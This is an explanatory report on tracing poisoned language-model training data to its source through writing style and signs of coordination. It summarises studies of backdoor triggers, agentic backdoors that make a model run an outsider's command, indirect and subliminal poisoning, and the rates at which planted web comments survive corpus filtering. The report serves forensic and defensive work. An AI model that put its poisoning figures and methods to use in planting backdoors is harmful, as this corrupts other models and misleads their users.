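# Tracing Poisoned Training Data to Its Source by Writing Style and Signs of Coordination

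## What it means to trace poisoned training data to a source

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web, called the pretraining corpus. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, a stage called post-training. Almost anyone can publish on the web and so can try to get text into the pretraining corpus. Data poisoning means planting text there so that a model trained on it will behave as the planter wants.

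A single text planted this way is a poisoned document. A poisoning campaign is a set of poisoned documents planted for one purpose under common direction. The operator is the person or organisation that directs the campaign, even if someone else or a language model writes the text. A developer who finds one poisoned document will want to know what else the operator planted and who the operator is. Two older fields offer methods for finding out. Stylometry measures writing style to judge who wrote a text, and the study of coordinated accounts and websites looks for behaviour too similar to be chance. Researchers have rarely tried either on a poisoned training corpus, so most of the evidence comes from related problems.

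NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a working model back to its source in the training set. The source in this case is a group of training samples, and finding them is called traceback. Identifying the people responsible for those samples is a separate task that needs different evidence.

### How a web page gets into a corpus

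Several well-known open corpora come almost entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawler saves the raw code of each page, and software extracts the main text, leaving out menus and other navigation or layout elements. Filters then drop documents that are in the wrong language or look too short, too repetitive or badly written. Another step removes duplicates.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted reader comment would get through text extraction and filtering. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of pages, they replaced real comments with their own text. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the substitutes, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would get through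 on about 0.13% of all pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters they used. No planted advertisements got through, because the crawler saves the page before the advert loads. The study tested only one set of filters and posted nothing on live sites, where spam defences would probably lower the estimate.

At that low rate, an operator would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages to land 250 comments in a corpus, so nearly all the traces of such a campaign would be on the sites themselves. The corpus keeps mostly bare text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, the rewriting eliminated gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Because a claim can survive rewriting even when its original style does not, an investigator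 studying style would need the text from before the rewrite.

### Hidden triggers and the 250-document study

Poisoned documents can install a backdoor in a model. The model then does something unusual when a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in its input, and otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. Poisoned documents can also work without a trigger, by repeating a claim or preference so that the model's answers on that subject change for everyone.

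Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested poisoning with and without triggers. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 0.1% of which were poisoned. After post-training, the models still produced gibberish or leaked their prompt when given a trigger, and still showed bias about products and facts without one. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's safety training did not measurably survive. But 0.1% is a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus, so if the poison required were a fixed percentage, the models with the largest corpora would be the hardest to poison.

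In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a set percentage of the training data, at least for simple behaviours. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size), and gave bigger models proportionally more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a few hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

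They scored the result by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, token by token. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. According to Anthropic, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage of the data when the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

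The team did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they left more complex behaviours to others. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since partly addressed these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining corpus, then gave models of up to 4 billion parameters a clean post-training as agents that operate a computer by typed commands. At 0.1% poison, the largest model ran an outsider's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking string, and on 10.5% when it was a string of odd characters. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005% poison, which is about 500,000 tokens of their corpus and close to the amount in the 250-document study.

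### Changing what a model believes

None of this establishes how many documents it takes to change what a model states as true. The 250-document study used a trigger string that clean text hardly ever contains, so nothing else in the corpus counteracted the poisoned documents. A claim about a vaccine or a war has to compete with whatever else the corpus contains on the subject, which is a reason to expect a different number, though nobody seems to have measured it at comparable scale.

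The closest experiments measure the amount of poisoned data in different ways. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that continued pretraining on a mix with 10% poisoned data preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time, rising to 27–33% when half the mix was poisoned, which suggests that the share matters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) instead varied the number of documents. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts gave a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The fine-tuning data contained only the false documents, which makes the poisoner's task far easier than if they were mixed into a web corpus.

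Graf and colleagues mixed poisoned text into pretraining data to make models favour one brand over a rival. When 0.001% of tokens were poisoned, their 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the promoted brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of poison from that of its share of the data, because at any given share the larger models were also trained on more poison.

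Training on false statements may change a model's answers to direct questions much more than its behavior in other tasks that depend on the same facts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, 1,000 per target. When asked directly, the models chose the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In a guessing game that depended on the same facts, they made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements.

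The more documents an attacker has to plant, the more evidence an investigator has to work with. A backdoor might require only a few hundred documents among billions. If changing a model's belief takes many more, the campaign will be more expensive to run and easier to notice.

### Retrieval poisoning

Many chatbots now search the web while they answer. Retrieval poisoning means planting pages for that search to find, and it leaves the trained model unchanged. Taking down the pages or switching off search should remove the effect. A false claim that persists with search off must come from the model itself.

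Reports of propaganda in chatbot answers often don't establish how it got there. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues audited chatbots that sometimes cited Kremlin-linked sites. They considered whether someone had seeded the web in the hope of reaching training data, or whether the chatbots had used these sites because good sources barely covered the subject. Their small study found little evidence of deliberate seeding. Every chatbot they audited had web search built in, so the study could hardly have shown that training data was responsible. A single operation may well target both training data and web search, as Axios reported of the Moscow-based Pravda network in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

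Investigators also usually have less evidence about a training document than about a page that a chatbot has just retrieved. The retrieved page has an address and usually a live site behind it, while the training document may have disappeared from the web years before anyone looks for it. Corpus builders also discarded most of what surrounded the text when they extracted it.

### Four questions about a suspicious document

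Someone with a suspicious document can ask whether it is poisoned, which other documents belong with it, what wrote it, and who directed the work. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Whether a document is poisoned depends on intent, and neither a false claim nor an effect on a model proves intent. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts from January 2020 that blamed Australia's bushfires on more than 180 arrested arsonists. Police had charged only 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The trained models produced answers asserting arson arrests 15 times out of 36, compared with once out of 36 after neutral training. The posts had the effect of poison, but their writers were presumably addressing other Facebook users. A document can also shift a model's beliefs despite warning that its claims are false. *Believe It or Not* (2025)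 found that labelling synthetic training documents as false did little to stop models absorbing their more plausible claims.

Grouping means deciding which documents share a source, without saying who the source is, while attribution means naming the source. A separate question is what wrote the text, which may be a person or a language model, called the generating model. Knowing what wrote the text is not a substitute for grouping or attribution, as two hypothetical cases show.

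If one operator used five generating models, each for a fifth of the documents, a detector that identified the generating model perfectly would sort the campaign into five groups. An investigator who treated each group as a campaign would report five small ones. Joining them would require evidence that links the groups, such as a shared claim or a link to the same site. If five unrelated operators all used the same popular model, the detector would produce a single group. It could contain documents from a state propaganda office and a seller of diet pills, along with every innocent page the model helped to write. Treating that group as one campaign is arguably the worse mistake, because it blames one party for another's work.

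Human writers raise the same problem, since an operator can hire several writers and a freelancer can work for several operators. A single model can also write in many styles. Hu and colleagues had one model write their poisoned documents in up to 50 styles, including changelogs and forum answers, so that the documents would vary.

### What poisoned documents may have in common

Grouping has to rest on shared features, and each kind has an innocent or misleading explanation.

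| Shared feature | Why it may tie documents together | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rare phrase has little reason to turn up on unrelated pages | An ordinary-looking trigger also occurs in clean text |
| Claim | A model needs repetition to learn it | Believers, journalists and critics repeat it as well |
| Template | The same parts come in the same order | Many writers use public formats |
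| Style | Writers and models have habits | Genre changes style, and strangers share models |
| Links | Documents point to an address the operator controls | Unrelated pages link to popular sites |
| Hosting | Sites share a server or an owner | Planted comments sit on other people's sites |

Campaigns can differ widely in the features on this list. The documents in the 250-document study shared a trigger and a rigid template, which anyone comparing two of them would have noticed. Hu and colleagues' documents varied in subject and style, but each tied the trigger to the same command, which fetched a file from one fixed address. The comments in Graf and colleagues' scenario would share a claim but be scattered across thousands of strangers' websites. An operator can easily vary most of these features, but the lesson the model is meant to learn looks harder to vary because it has to recur in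 some form.

### Indirect poisoning

Some poisoning avoids even that. In indirect poisoning, the intended behaviour appears in none of the documents.

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, wanted to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They chose a secret prompt and response, worked out how training on the pair would change a model, and searched for other text that would push the model in the same direction. With less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned, a model pretrained from scratch gave the secret response so reliably that the odds of a coincidence were below 1 in 10⁵⁵, even though the secret pair was never in the corpus. However, the planted text was a jumble of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it low quality.

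Poisoned text can also be readable. In *PoisonedParrot*, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ordinary-looking paragraphs, each containing just a few consecutive words of a copyrighted passage. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with these paragraphs making up 2% of the data, and it reproduced the passage about as closely as a model trained on 30 full copies. Each paragraph reveals little by itself, but together the fragments overlap and cover the passage. The evidence of poisoning is therefore visible only across the group, and an investigator would have to suspect which passage to look for.

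Subliminal learning leaves even less to compare. A model with some trait writes text about something else, and a second model trained on that text acquires the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) showed this with faithful paraphrases. Training on them raised a preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the content had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. The evidence so far comes mostly from pairs in which both models are the same. The effect of diluting the data is also unpredictable. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which replacing a quarter of the data with text from an unbiased model nearly ended the transfer, but in its own experiments clean data could strengthen it. If such a method ever worked through a web corpus, the documents might share nothing visible except the model that wrote them, which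 would not be enough to distinguish between two operators using the same model.

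## How style becomes evidence of common authorship, and what a huge corpus demands of it

Stylometry depends on habits that few writers notice, such as how often they use "of" or "but". To group documents by style, an investigator turns each one into numbers, measures how close two documents are, and then works out how often unrelated documents would come that close by chance. In a corpus of millions of documents, chance matches can far outnumber real ones even when the measure of style is very good.

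### Counting common words

*Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) points out that stylometry uses a text's most frequent words, such as "the" and "and", which researchers studying its topic usually discard because they appear everywhere. Function words (articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions) occur in texts on any subject, and people use them with little thought.

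The classic measure built on them is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. The analyst lists the most frequent words in a collection of texts, usually between 50 and 500 of them according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), and works out how often each text uses each word. The next step puts all the words on one scale. The analyst takes a word's frequency in a text, subtracts its mean frequency across the collection, and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the text lies above or below average. Delta is the mean absolute difference between two texts' z-scores:

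Δ(A, B) = ( |z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + |z₂(A) − z₂(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)| ) / n

Here n is the number of words on the list, and a smaller Delta means the texts are more similar. The invented example below compares a questioned text, Q, with texts by two candidates, A and B. It uses only three words and gives their frequencies per 1,000 words.

| Word | Collection mean | Standard deviation | Q | A | B | z-score gap, Q and A | z-score gap, Q and B |
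|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 | 64 | 66 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 | 26 | 32 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| but | 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Averaging the gaps gives a Delta of 0.40 between Q and A, and 1.38 between Q and B, so A is the better match. Although B is closer to Q in its use of "the", the difference between the two scores comes mostly from "but". Texts in this collection hardly differ in how often they use that word, so a gap of 2.5 per thousand is large.

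Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) showed in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* that, without the scaling, a few very common words dominate the total and words below about the hundredth place on the list contribute almost nothing. They also found that a variant called Cosine Delta grouped novels by author more reliably than the original Delta. Cosine Delta treats each text's z-scores as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows, which depends on the pattern of a writer's preferences but not on their overall strength.

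*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) explains that the collection mean cancels out when one z-score is subtracted from another. Each word's contribution is the difference in its frequency between the two texts, divided by its standard deviation across the collection. An analyst can therefore list the words that distinguish two texts and check whether they make sense. Delta still depends on the collection through the standard deviations. In a web corpus that mixes forum posts with legal notices and product pages, much of the variation in how often "but" appears will come from the kind of page. This raises the standard deviation and makes differences between writers look smaller.

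A more basic problem is that word frequencies are unreliable in short documents. At 4 uses per 1,000 words, "but" should appear twice in a 500-word page. One extra use raises the frequency by 2 per 1,000, or two standard deviations in the example above. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) gives the usual requirements as several thousand words of known writing from each candidate and at least several hundred words of questioned text. The texts should also be of similar kinds, have one author each, and not be heavily edited. A planted reader comment will often be too short. The documents in the 250-document study would also be unsuitable, because much of their length was random tokens, where word frequencies don't reflect an author's style.

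### Character sequences and the problem of subject matter

A character n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters, counting spaces and punctuation. The phrase "if the" contains the 4-grams "if t", "f th" and " the". Counts of character n-grams reflect word endings, punctuation habits and spelling as well as function words. A short text also contains many more characters than words.

However, character n-grams also pick up subject matter. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "f th", which occurs in both "of the" and "grief therapy". Two strangers who write about grief therapy will therefore look a little more alike than they should. Likewise, a measure that responds to subject matter would group a poisoning campaign with everyone else who discusses its claim.

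Analysts deal with this by masking content. They keep function words and punctuation and replace the other words with a symbol or a part of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". Masking removes the claim from the comparison, so an investigator can consider it as separate evidence.

The impostors method usually uses character n-grams and adds a comparison with other writers. The analyst collects texts by impostors, people who did not write the questioned document. A program then picks a random subset of the n-grams, checks whether the questioned document is closer to the known author's text or to an impostor's, and repeats this many times with new subsets. If the known author wrote the document, their text should remain the closer one whichever n-grams the program picks. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of impostors. Nini and colleagues cite earlier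 tests on chat logs in which accuracy was 0.92 when the impostor texts were also chat logs, but 0.54, little better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles.

### Learned style embeddings

Choosing features by hand takes expertise, and a set that suits one collection may not suit another. *Learning Stylometric Representations for Authorship Analysis* (Ding, Fung and colleagues, 2016) was an early paper to use a neural network to learn features from unlabelled text. More recent systems learn from text whose authors are known. They turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a space with many dimensions, and are trained to place documents by the same author close together.

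A widely used example is LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations, which Rivera-Soto and colleagues published in 2021. They trained it on millions of Reddit posts by a contrastive method. Each training step takes posts by several authors and adjusts the network to bring posts by the same person closer together and push posts by different people apart. LUAR reads short passages drawn at random from a document and combines them into one embedding. To compare two documents, the analyst computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

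The network learns what tends to distinguish writers in general, so it can compare authors who were not in its training data, as the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) explains. That suits a web corpus, where nobody has a list of authors in advance. Each document also needs only one pass through the network.

It is harder to say what LUAR has learned. People who post on Reddit often return to the same subjects, so subject matter would help the network tell them apart during training. Its developers used a varied set of authors to discourage reliance on topic, but *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) concedes that separating style completely from topic may be impossible. Masking content is also awkward, because networks like LUAR learned from unmasked text. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship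 Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) compared several methods, masking content for those that count n-grams but leaving it in for LUAR and a similar system, STAR.

### Predicting a text with a language model

A language model gives a probability to each token of a text in turn. A model that has learned one person's writing habits should give higher probabilities to the tokens in that person's other writing, and several methods use this.

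The most direct method is to train one model per author. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on the books of each of eight well-known novelists. They then gave every model a book left out of training and assigned the book to the author whose model predicted it best. All the assignments were correct. But training each model required 643,041 tokens of its author's work, which is more than all the poison in the 250-document study. The method also uses subject matter. The models still picked up recognisable patterns for six of the eight authors when function words were removed, and for five when only function words were left.

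LambdaG, Nini and colleagues' method, needs much less text. It uses simple models to predict each token in masked sentences from up to nine tokens before it. The analyst builds one such "grammar model" from the known author's writing and many others from equal amounts of other people's. For example, the questioned text might contain "the N V over". If the author's model gives "over" a probability of 0.20 there and a typical reference model gives it 0.05, the word is four times as probable under the author's grammar. The program takes the logarithm of this ratio, averages it over the reference models, and adds up the results for every token in the text. Rare habits therefore add a lot to the total, while those that everyone shares add close to nothing.

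A large general-purpose model can do the comparison without any further training. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite two texts in a neutral style. They then gave a model the neutral and original versions of one text as an example, followed by the neutral version of the other, and measured the probability it assigned to the other's original wording. The neutral versions supply the content, so any increase in probability from the example should come from its style. Some texts are easier to predict than others regardless of who wrote them, so the team had to correct for this by also measuring the probability without the example, or with examples by other people.

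### Closed lists, open lists, verification and clustering

How much evidence a similarity score must provide depends on the question. With a closed list, the analyst knows that one of the candidates wrote the text and only needs to find the best match. Wang illustrates this with the game company Machine Zone, which sued over an anonymous review on the employer-rating site Glassdoor. The company did not analyse the reviewer's style, so Wang simulated the search, using 17 other writers in place of its employees. A simple classifier based on function words ranked the right person first, with a probability of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 for guessing. The classifier would have ranked someone first even if the true author had not been among the candidates.

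With an open list of candidates, the author may not be on it. The best match must therefore also score above a threshold, which has to work for every text the analyst might test. Miralles-González and colleagues note that the same requirement applies to authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. There are no other candidates to compare, so the decision depends entirely on how high the score is.

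Clustering sorts a whole collection into groups by author. When Evert and colleagues tested Delta on clustering, they used 75 novels, three each by 25 authors, and told the program to make 25 groups. Someone searching a training corpus doesn't know how many groups to ask for, and a campaign may contain ten documents or ten thousand. Most documents belong to no campaign, so a method that puts every document in a group will report campaigns that don't exist. Realistically, the task is a very large number of verifications, either between one known poisoned document and every other document or between all possible pairs.

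### Likelihood ratios

A similarity score alone is not enough to tell how probable it is that two texts share an author. In the blog posts that *PersonalBench* (2026) used to check LUAR, the average similarity was 0.756 for texts by the same author and 0.626 for texts by different authors. A score of 0.7 lies between these averages and doesn't mean a 70% chance of common authorship.

Forensic scientists express such evidence as a likelihood ratio:

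likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the authors are the same) / P(evidence, if the authors are different)

If a score as high as the one observed turns up in 50% of same-author pairs and 5% of different-author pairs, the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours different authors. Analysts often report the ratio's base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 4 and a ratio of 1 becomes 0.

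To turn scores into ratios, the analyst needs calibration. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare it with weather forecasting. If rain follows only 60% of the forecasts that gave it a 70% chance, the forecaster is overconfident, and past records can be used to correct the figures. For authorship, the analyst scores many pairs of texts whose authors are known and fits a line to the results:

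log likelihood ratio = α + β × score

The constants α and β shift and stretch the scores until they agree with how often each score occurs in the two kinds of pair. The usual check is a penalty called C_llr, computed on further pairs with known answers. If LR is the ratio the system gave a pair, the penalty is log₂(1 + 1/LR) for a same-author pair and log₂(1 + LR) for a different-author pair. C_llr averages the two kinds of pair with equal weight. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, which favors neither conclusion, has a C_llr of exactly 1. Giving a ratio of 1,000 to a different-author pair adds a penalty of about 10 for that pair, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

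LambdaG shows how far off uncalibrated scores can be. Its scores have the form of log likelihood ratios, but Barlow and colleagues found many between 50 and 100, and one above 3,300. Taken literally, even the lower scores would be stronger evidence than DNA provides. On all twelve collections that Nini and colleagues tested, the raw scores had a C_llr above 1, which is worse than no evidence. Calibration lowered it to between 0.25 and 0.89.

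Barlow and colleagues think the inflation comes from adding up tokens as if each were a fresh piece of evidence. A writer who has used a phrase once is likely to use it again, so the fifth occurrence is much weaker evidence than the first. Long or repetitive texts therefore get inflated scores. An impostor could exploit this. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, he wrote emails in her name and imitated her fondness for semicolons, using even more of them than she had. A simple sum would have counted every semicolon as evidence that she was the author. The team tried two corrections that shrink the score according to a text's length or repetitiveness. The better one beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests without needing any calibration pairs.

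Ordinary calibration needs pairs of texts whose authorship is known, and they should resemble the case in genre and length. That requirement is hard to meet for a web corpus, because an investigator would need pairs of comments, product pages or news articles with reliable authorship, taken from the same sources and passed through the same text extraction. The method of choosing the different-author pairs can also change the ratio. Barlow and colleagues describe three options: pairing the questioned text with other people's writing, pairing the known author's text with it, or leaving both out and using only unrelated authors. There is little research on which is best.

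### Two hundred and fifty documents among ten million

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 does not mean that common authorship is 1,000 times as probable as the alternative. That also depends on how probable it was before anyone looked at the style. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from everything known beforehand. In court, the analyst normally reports only the ratio and leaves the prior to the judge or jury. An investigator searching a corpus has to supply both.

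Suppose one person wrote 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 million, and nobody else wrote more than one document. The 250 documents form 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 pairs, out of about 5 × 10¹³ pairs in the whole corpus. The prior odds that a randomly picked pair shares an author are therefore about 1 to 1.6 billion.

Suppose the investigator has a style test with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, an illustrative and generous figure. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 1.6 million, so almost every match is false. A test that accepted every true pair and only one false pair in a thousand would return about 31,000 true matches and 50 billion false ones. The ratio would have to be 1.6 billion for a match to be as likely true as false.

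If another clue, such as a rare phrase or the results of working back from the model's behaviour, first narrows the corpus to 2,000 documents that include all 250, the pool contains 1,999,000 pairs. The same 31,125 pairs are true, so the prior odds rise to about 1 to 63. With a ratio of 1,000, the posterior odds are almost 16 to 1, and about 94% of matches are true.

Starting from a document already known to be poisoned also helps, because the investigator has to compare it only with each of the others.

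| Search | True matches available | False matches possible | Prior odds | Share of matches that are true, if the ratio is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs in 10 million documents | 31,125 | about 5 × 10¹³ | 1 to 1.6 billion | 0.00006% |
| One known document against 10 million | 249 | 9,999,750 | 1 to 40,000 | 2.4% |
| All pairs in a pool of 2,000 | 31,125 | 1,967,875 | 1 to 63 | 94% |
| One known document against the pool | 249 | 1,750 | 1 to 7 | 99.3% |

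Real corpora can be much larger than this. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the odds would be 10,000 times longer for a search of all pairs and 100 times longer for a search from one known document. The search would also be slow. Even for 10 million documents, checking every pair at a million pairs a second would take about 19 months, although there are ways to find an embedding's nearest neighbours without comparing it with every other embedding.

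The 94% depends on the pool containing the whole campaign. If the clue identified only half of the campaign's documents, the pool would have 125 poisoned documents and 7,750 true pairs, because the number of pairs falls with the square of the number of documents. About 80% of matches would then be true, and the style test couldn't find the other 125 documents because they aren't in the pool.

It depends even more on the ratio of same-author to different-author pairs. Published tests mostly use equal numbers of each, so a much larger share of their matches are true than would be in a corpus search. On Amazon reviews, one of the collections where it performed best, LambdaG accepted 1,107 of 1,200 same-author pairs and 97 of 1,200 different-author pairs, according to Nini and colleagues, so 92% of the accepted pairs were true. But the likelihood ratio was only about 11, meaning that a same-author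 pair was about 11 times as likely to be accepted as a different-author pair. With the same error rates, about 15% of matches in the pool of 2,000 would be true, and a search of the full 10 million documents would produce about four trillion false matches.

A stricter threshold would raise the ratio but miss more true pairs. It is hard to measure how much the ratio would rise. Suppose a threshold accepts half the true pairs and one false pair in 2,000, which gives a ratio of 1,000. In a test with 1,200 false pairs, it would probably accept none of them, and that result could not show whether the real rate was one in 2,000 or one in 20,000.

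The example also leaves out innocent people who write a lot. A blogger with 1,000 posts in the corpus accounts for 499,500 same-author pairs, 16 times as many as the campaign, and a perfect style test would find all of them. Style can show that documents share an author, but the investigator needs other evidence to tell whether that author is a poisoner.

### From pairs to groups

The investigator wants to find a whole group of documents, and a test that is right about most pairs can still produce a bad group. In the earlier pool of 2,000, suppose the test accepts every true pair and one false pair in 1,000. There are 437,500 ways to pair a poisoned document with an innocent one, so about 437 of those pairs will match by mistake. If the mistakes fall at random, about 387 innocent documents will each match at least one poisoned document. An investigator who added every document that matched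 a poisoned one would have a group of 637 documents, 61% of them innocent, even though 94% of the pairwise matches were right. Adding whatever matched those documents, and repeating until nothing new matched, would bring in roughly four-fifths of all the innocent documents.

Requiring several matches may not remove the false ones, because the comparisons aren't independent. A document that resembles one member of the campaign will tend to resemble the others, since they share a style. Every poisoned document matches 249 others, and if the comparisons were independent, only about four innocent documents would match three or more poisoned ones by chance. But the 437 false matches could instead all come from two innocent people who happen to write like the poisoner, each matching most of the campaign, and then no rule about the number of matches would remove them.

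True matches depend on one another as well. If documents 1 and 2 have the same author, and so do documents 2 and 3, then documents 1 and 3 must too. Joining 250 documents takes only 249 correct links, and the other 30,876 pairs follow from them. An investigator who counted all 31,125 matches as separate pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the case.

Style is easier to distinguish when comparing sets of documents rather than single documents. In a 500-word document, chance alone moves the frequency of a word like "but", at 4 per 1,000, by about 2.8 per 1,000 either way. Across 250 such documents, that variation falls to about 0.18 per 1,000, small enough for differences between writers to be visible. *PersonalBench* reports that LUAR's AUC, the chance that a same-author pair scores above a different-author pair, rose from 0.76 for single blog posts to 0.96 when the comparison combined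 five posts.

The benchmark's creators knew who had written each post before they combined them. Verification between two sets assumes that each set has one author, and if an operator used several writers, the average style of their documents may match none of them. A wrongly included document also shifts the average and can make the next wrong document look like a better fit. Pooling therefore works best when the documents are grouped by evidence other than style, such as a link to the same website. The investigator can then ask whether two groups have the same author, which also requires far fewer comparisons. If the 2,000 documents are sorted into 40 groups, there are only 780 pairs of groups to compare.

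### Combining style with other clues

Likelihood ratios from different clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent, both among documents from different sources and among documents from a common source. Within each group, a match on one clue must not make a match on another more likely.

Suppose that one in 1,000 unrelated pairs of documents shares a template, one in 1,000 matches in style, and every pair from the campaign does both. If the two clues are independent, one unrelated pair in a million will match on both, and the combined likelihood ratio is a million. But a template fixes the order of the parts and much of the connecting language, so documents that share one may well match in style for that reason alone. If they always do, one unrelated pair in 1,000 will match on both, so the combined ratio is only 1,000, and multiplying the two separate ratios would overstate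 the evidence a thousandfold.

Claims and style also overlap, because people who repeat a claim often repeat its wording. Masking the content reduces the overlap, though quoted phrases and genre conventions can survive it. If an investigator suspects that two clues are related, it is safer to calibrate them together by counting how often unrelated documents match on both.

The same caution applies to narrowing the pool. If the clue was a shared subject, every document left in the pool is about that subject, and many may be the same kind of writing. Innocent documents will then resemble the poisoned ones more than random web pages do, so a style test with a ratio of 1,000 on random pages will have a lower ratio inside the pool. If the ratio fell to 100, the share of true matches would drop from 94% to 61%. The investigator therefore has to calibrate the style test on documents like those in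 the pool.

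## Tests of style attribution on human authors

Researchers measure the accuracy of stylometry on texts whose authors they know. In many tests, they have a short list of candidates and plenty of similar writing by each. Someone searching a web corpus for poisoned documents has neither advantage, so it matters how fast accuracy falls without them.

### From two candidates to 100,000

Stylometry's most famous early success, the attribution of the disputed Federalist Papers, came under nearly ideal conditions. The Federalist Papers are 85 anonymous essays from the late 18th century that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. The authorship of twelve was disputed, mainly between Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a comparison of the disputed essays with 48 known papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison. They considered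 165 words, mostly common ones with little connection to any topic. "Upon", for example, appears ten times in Hamilton's paper 34 and not once in Madison's paper 39. They concluded that Madison wrote the disputed essays, and *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) notes that most studies agree. Both men were writing for the same series on the same subject, so differences in topic and genre were unlikely to mislead the analysis.

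Wang reports that accuracy can still exceed 90% with 50 candidates and several thousand words from each. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tested 100,000 candidates in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012). They took three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had a program try to identify the blog they came from. The program turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, including function-word frequencies and measures of sentence structure. The team avoided features that reflect the topic and removed signatures.

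Narayanan summarised the results in a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The program's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. Accuracy rose with more text, from about 7.5% with one anonymous post to 25% with ten. It also rose to 30–35% for bloggers with 40 to 50 known posts, about twice the average number.

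The program could also decline to answer when its confidence was low. This raised its precision from 20% to over 80%, but it then identified only 10% of authors. At those rates it gave about 2.5 wrong answers for every 100 samples. However, every sample came from a blogger in the pool. If only one sample in 100 did, and the program still gave 2.5 wrong answers per 100, its precision would fall below 4%. An investigator tracing suspicious documents is closer to that second situation, because most of the documents are by people who aren't on any list of candidates.

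### The PAN competitions

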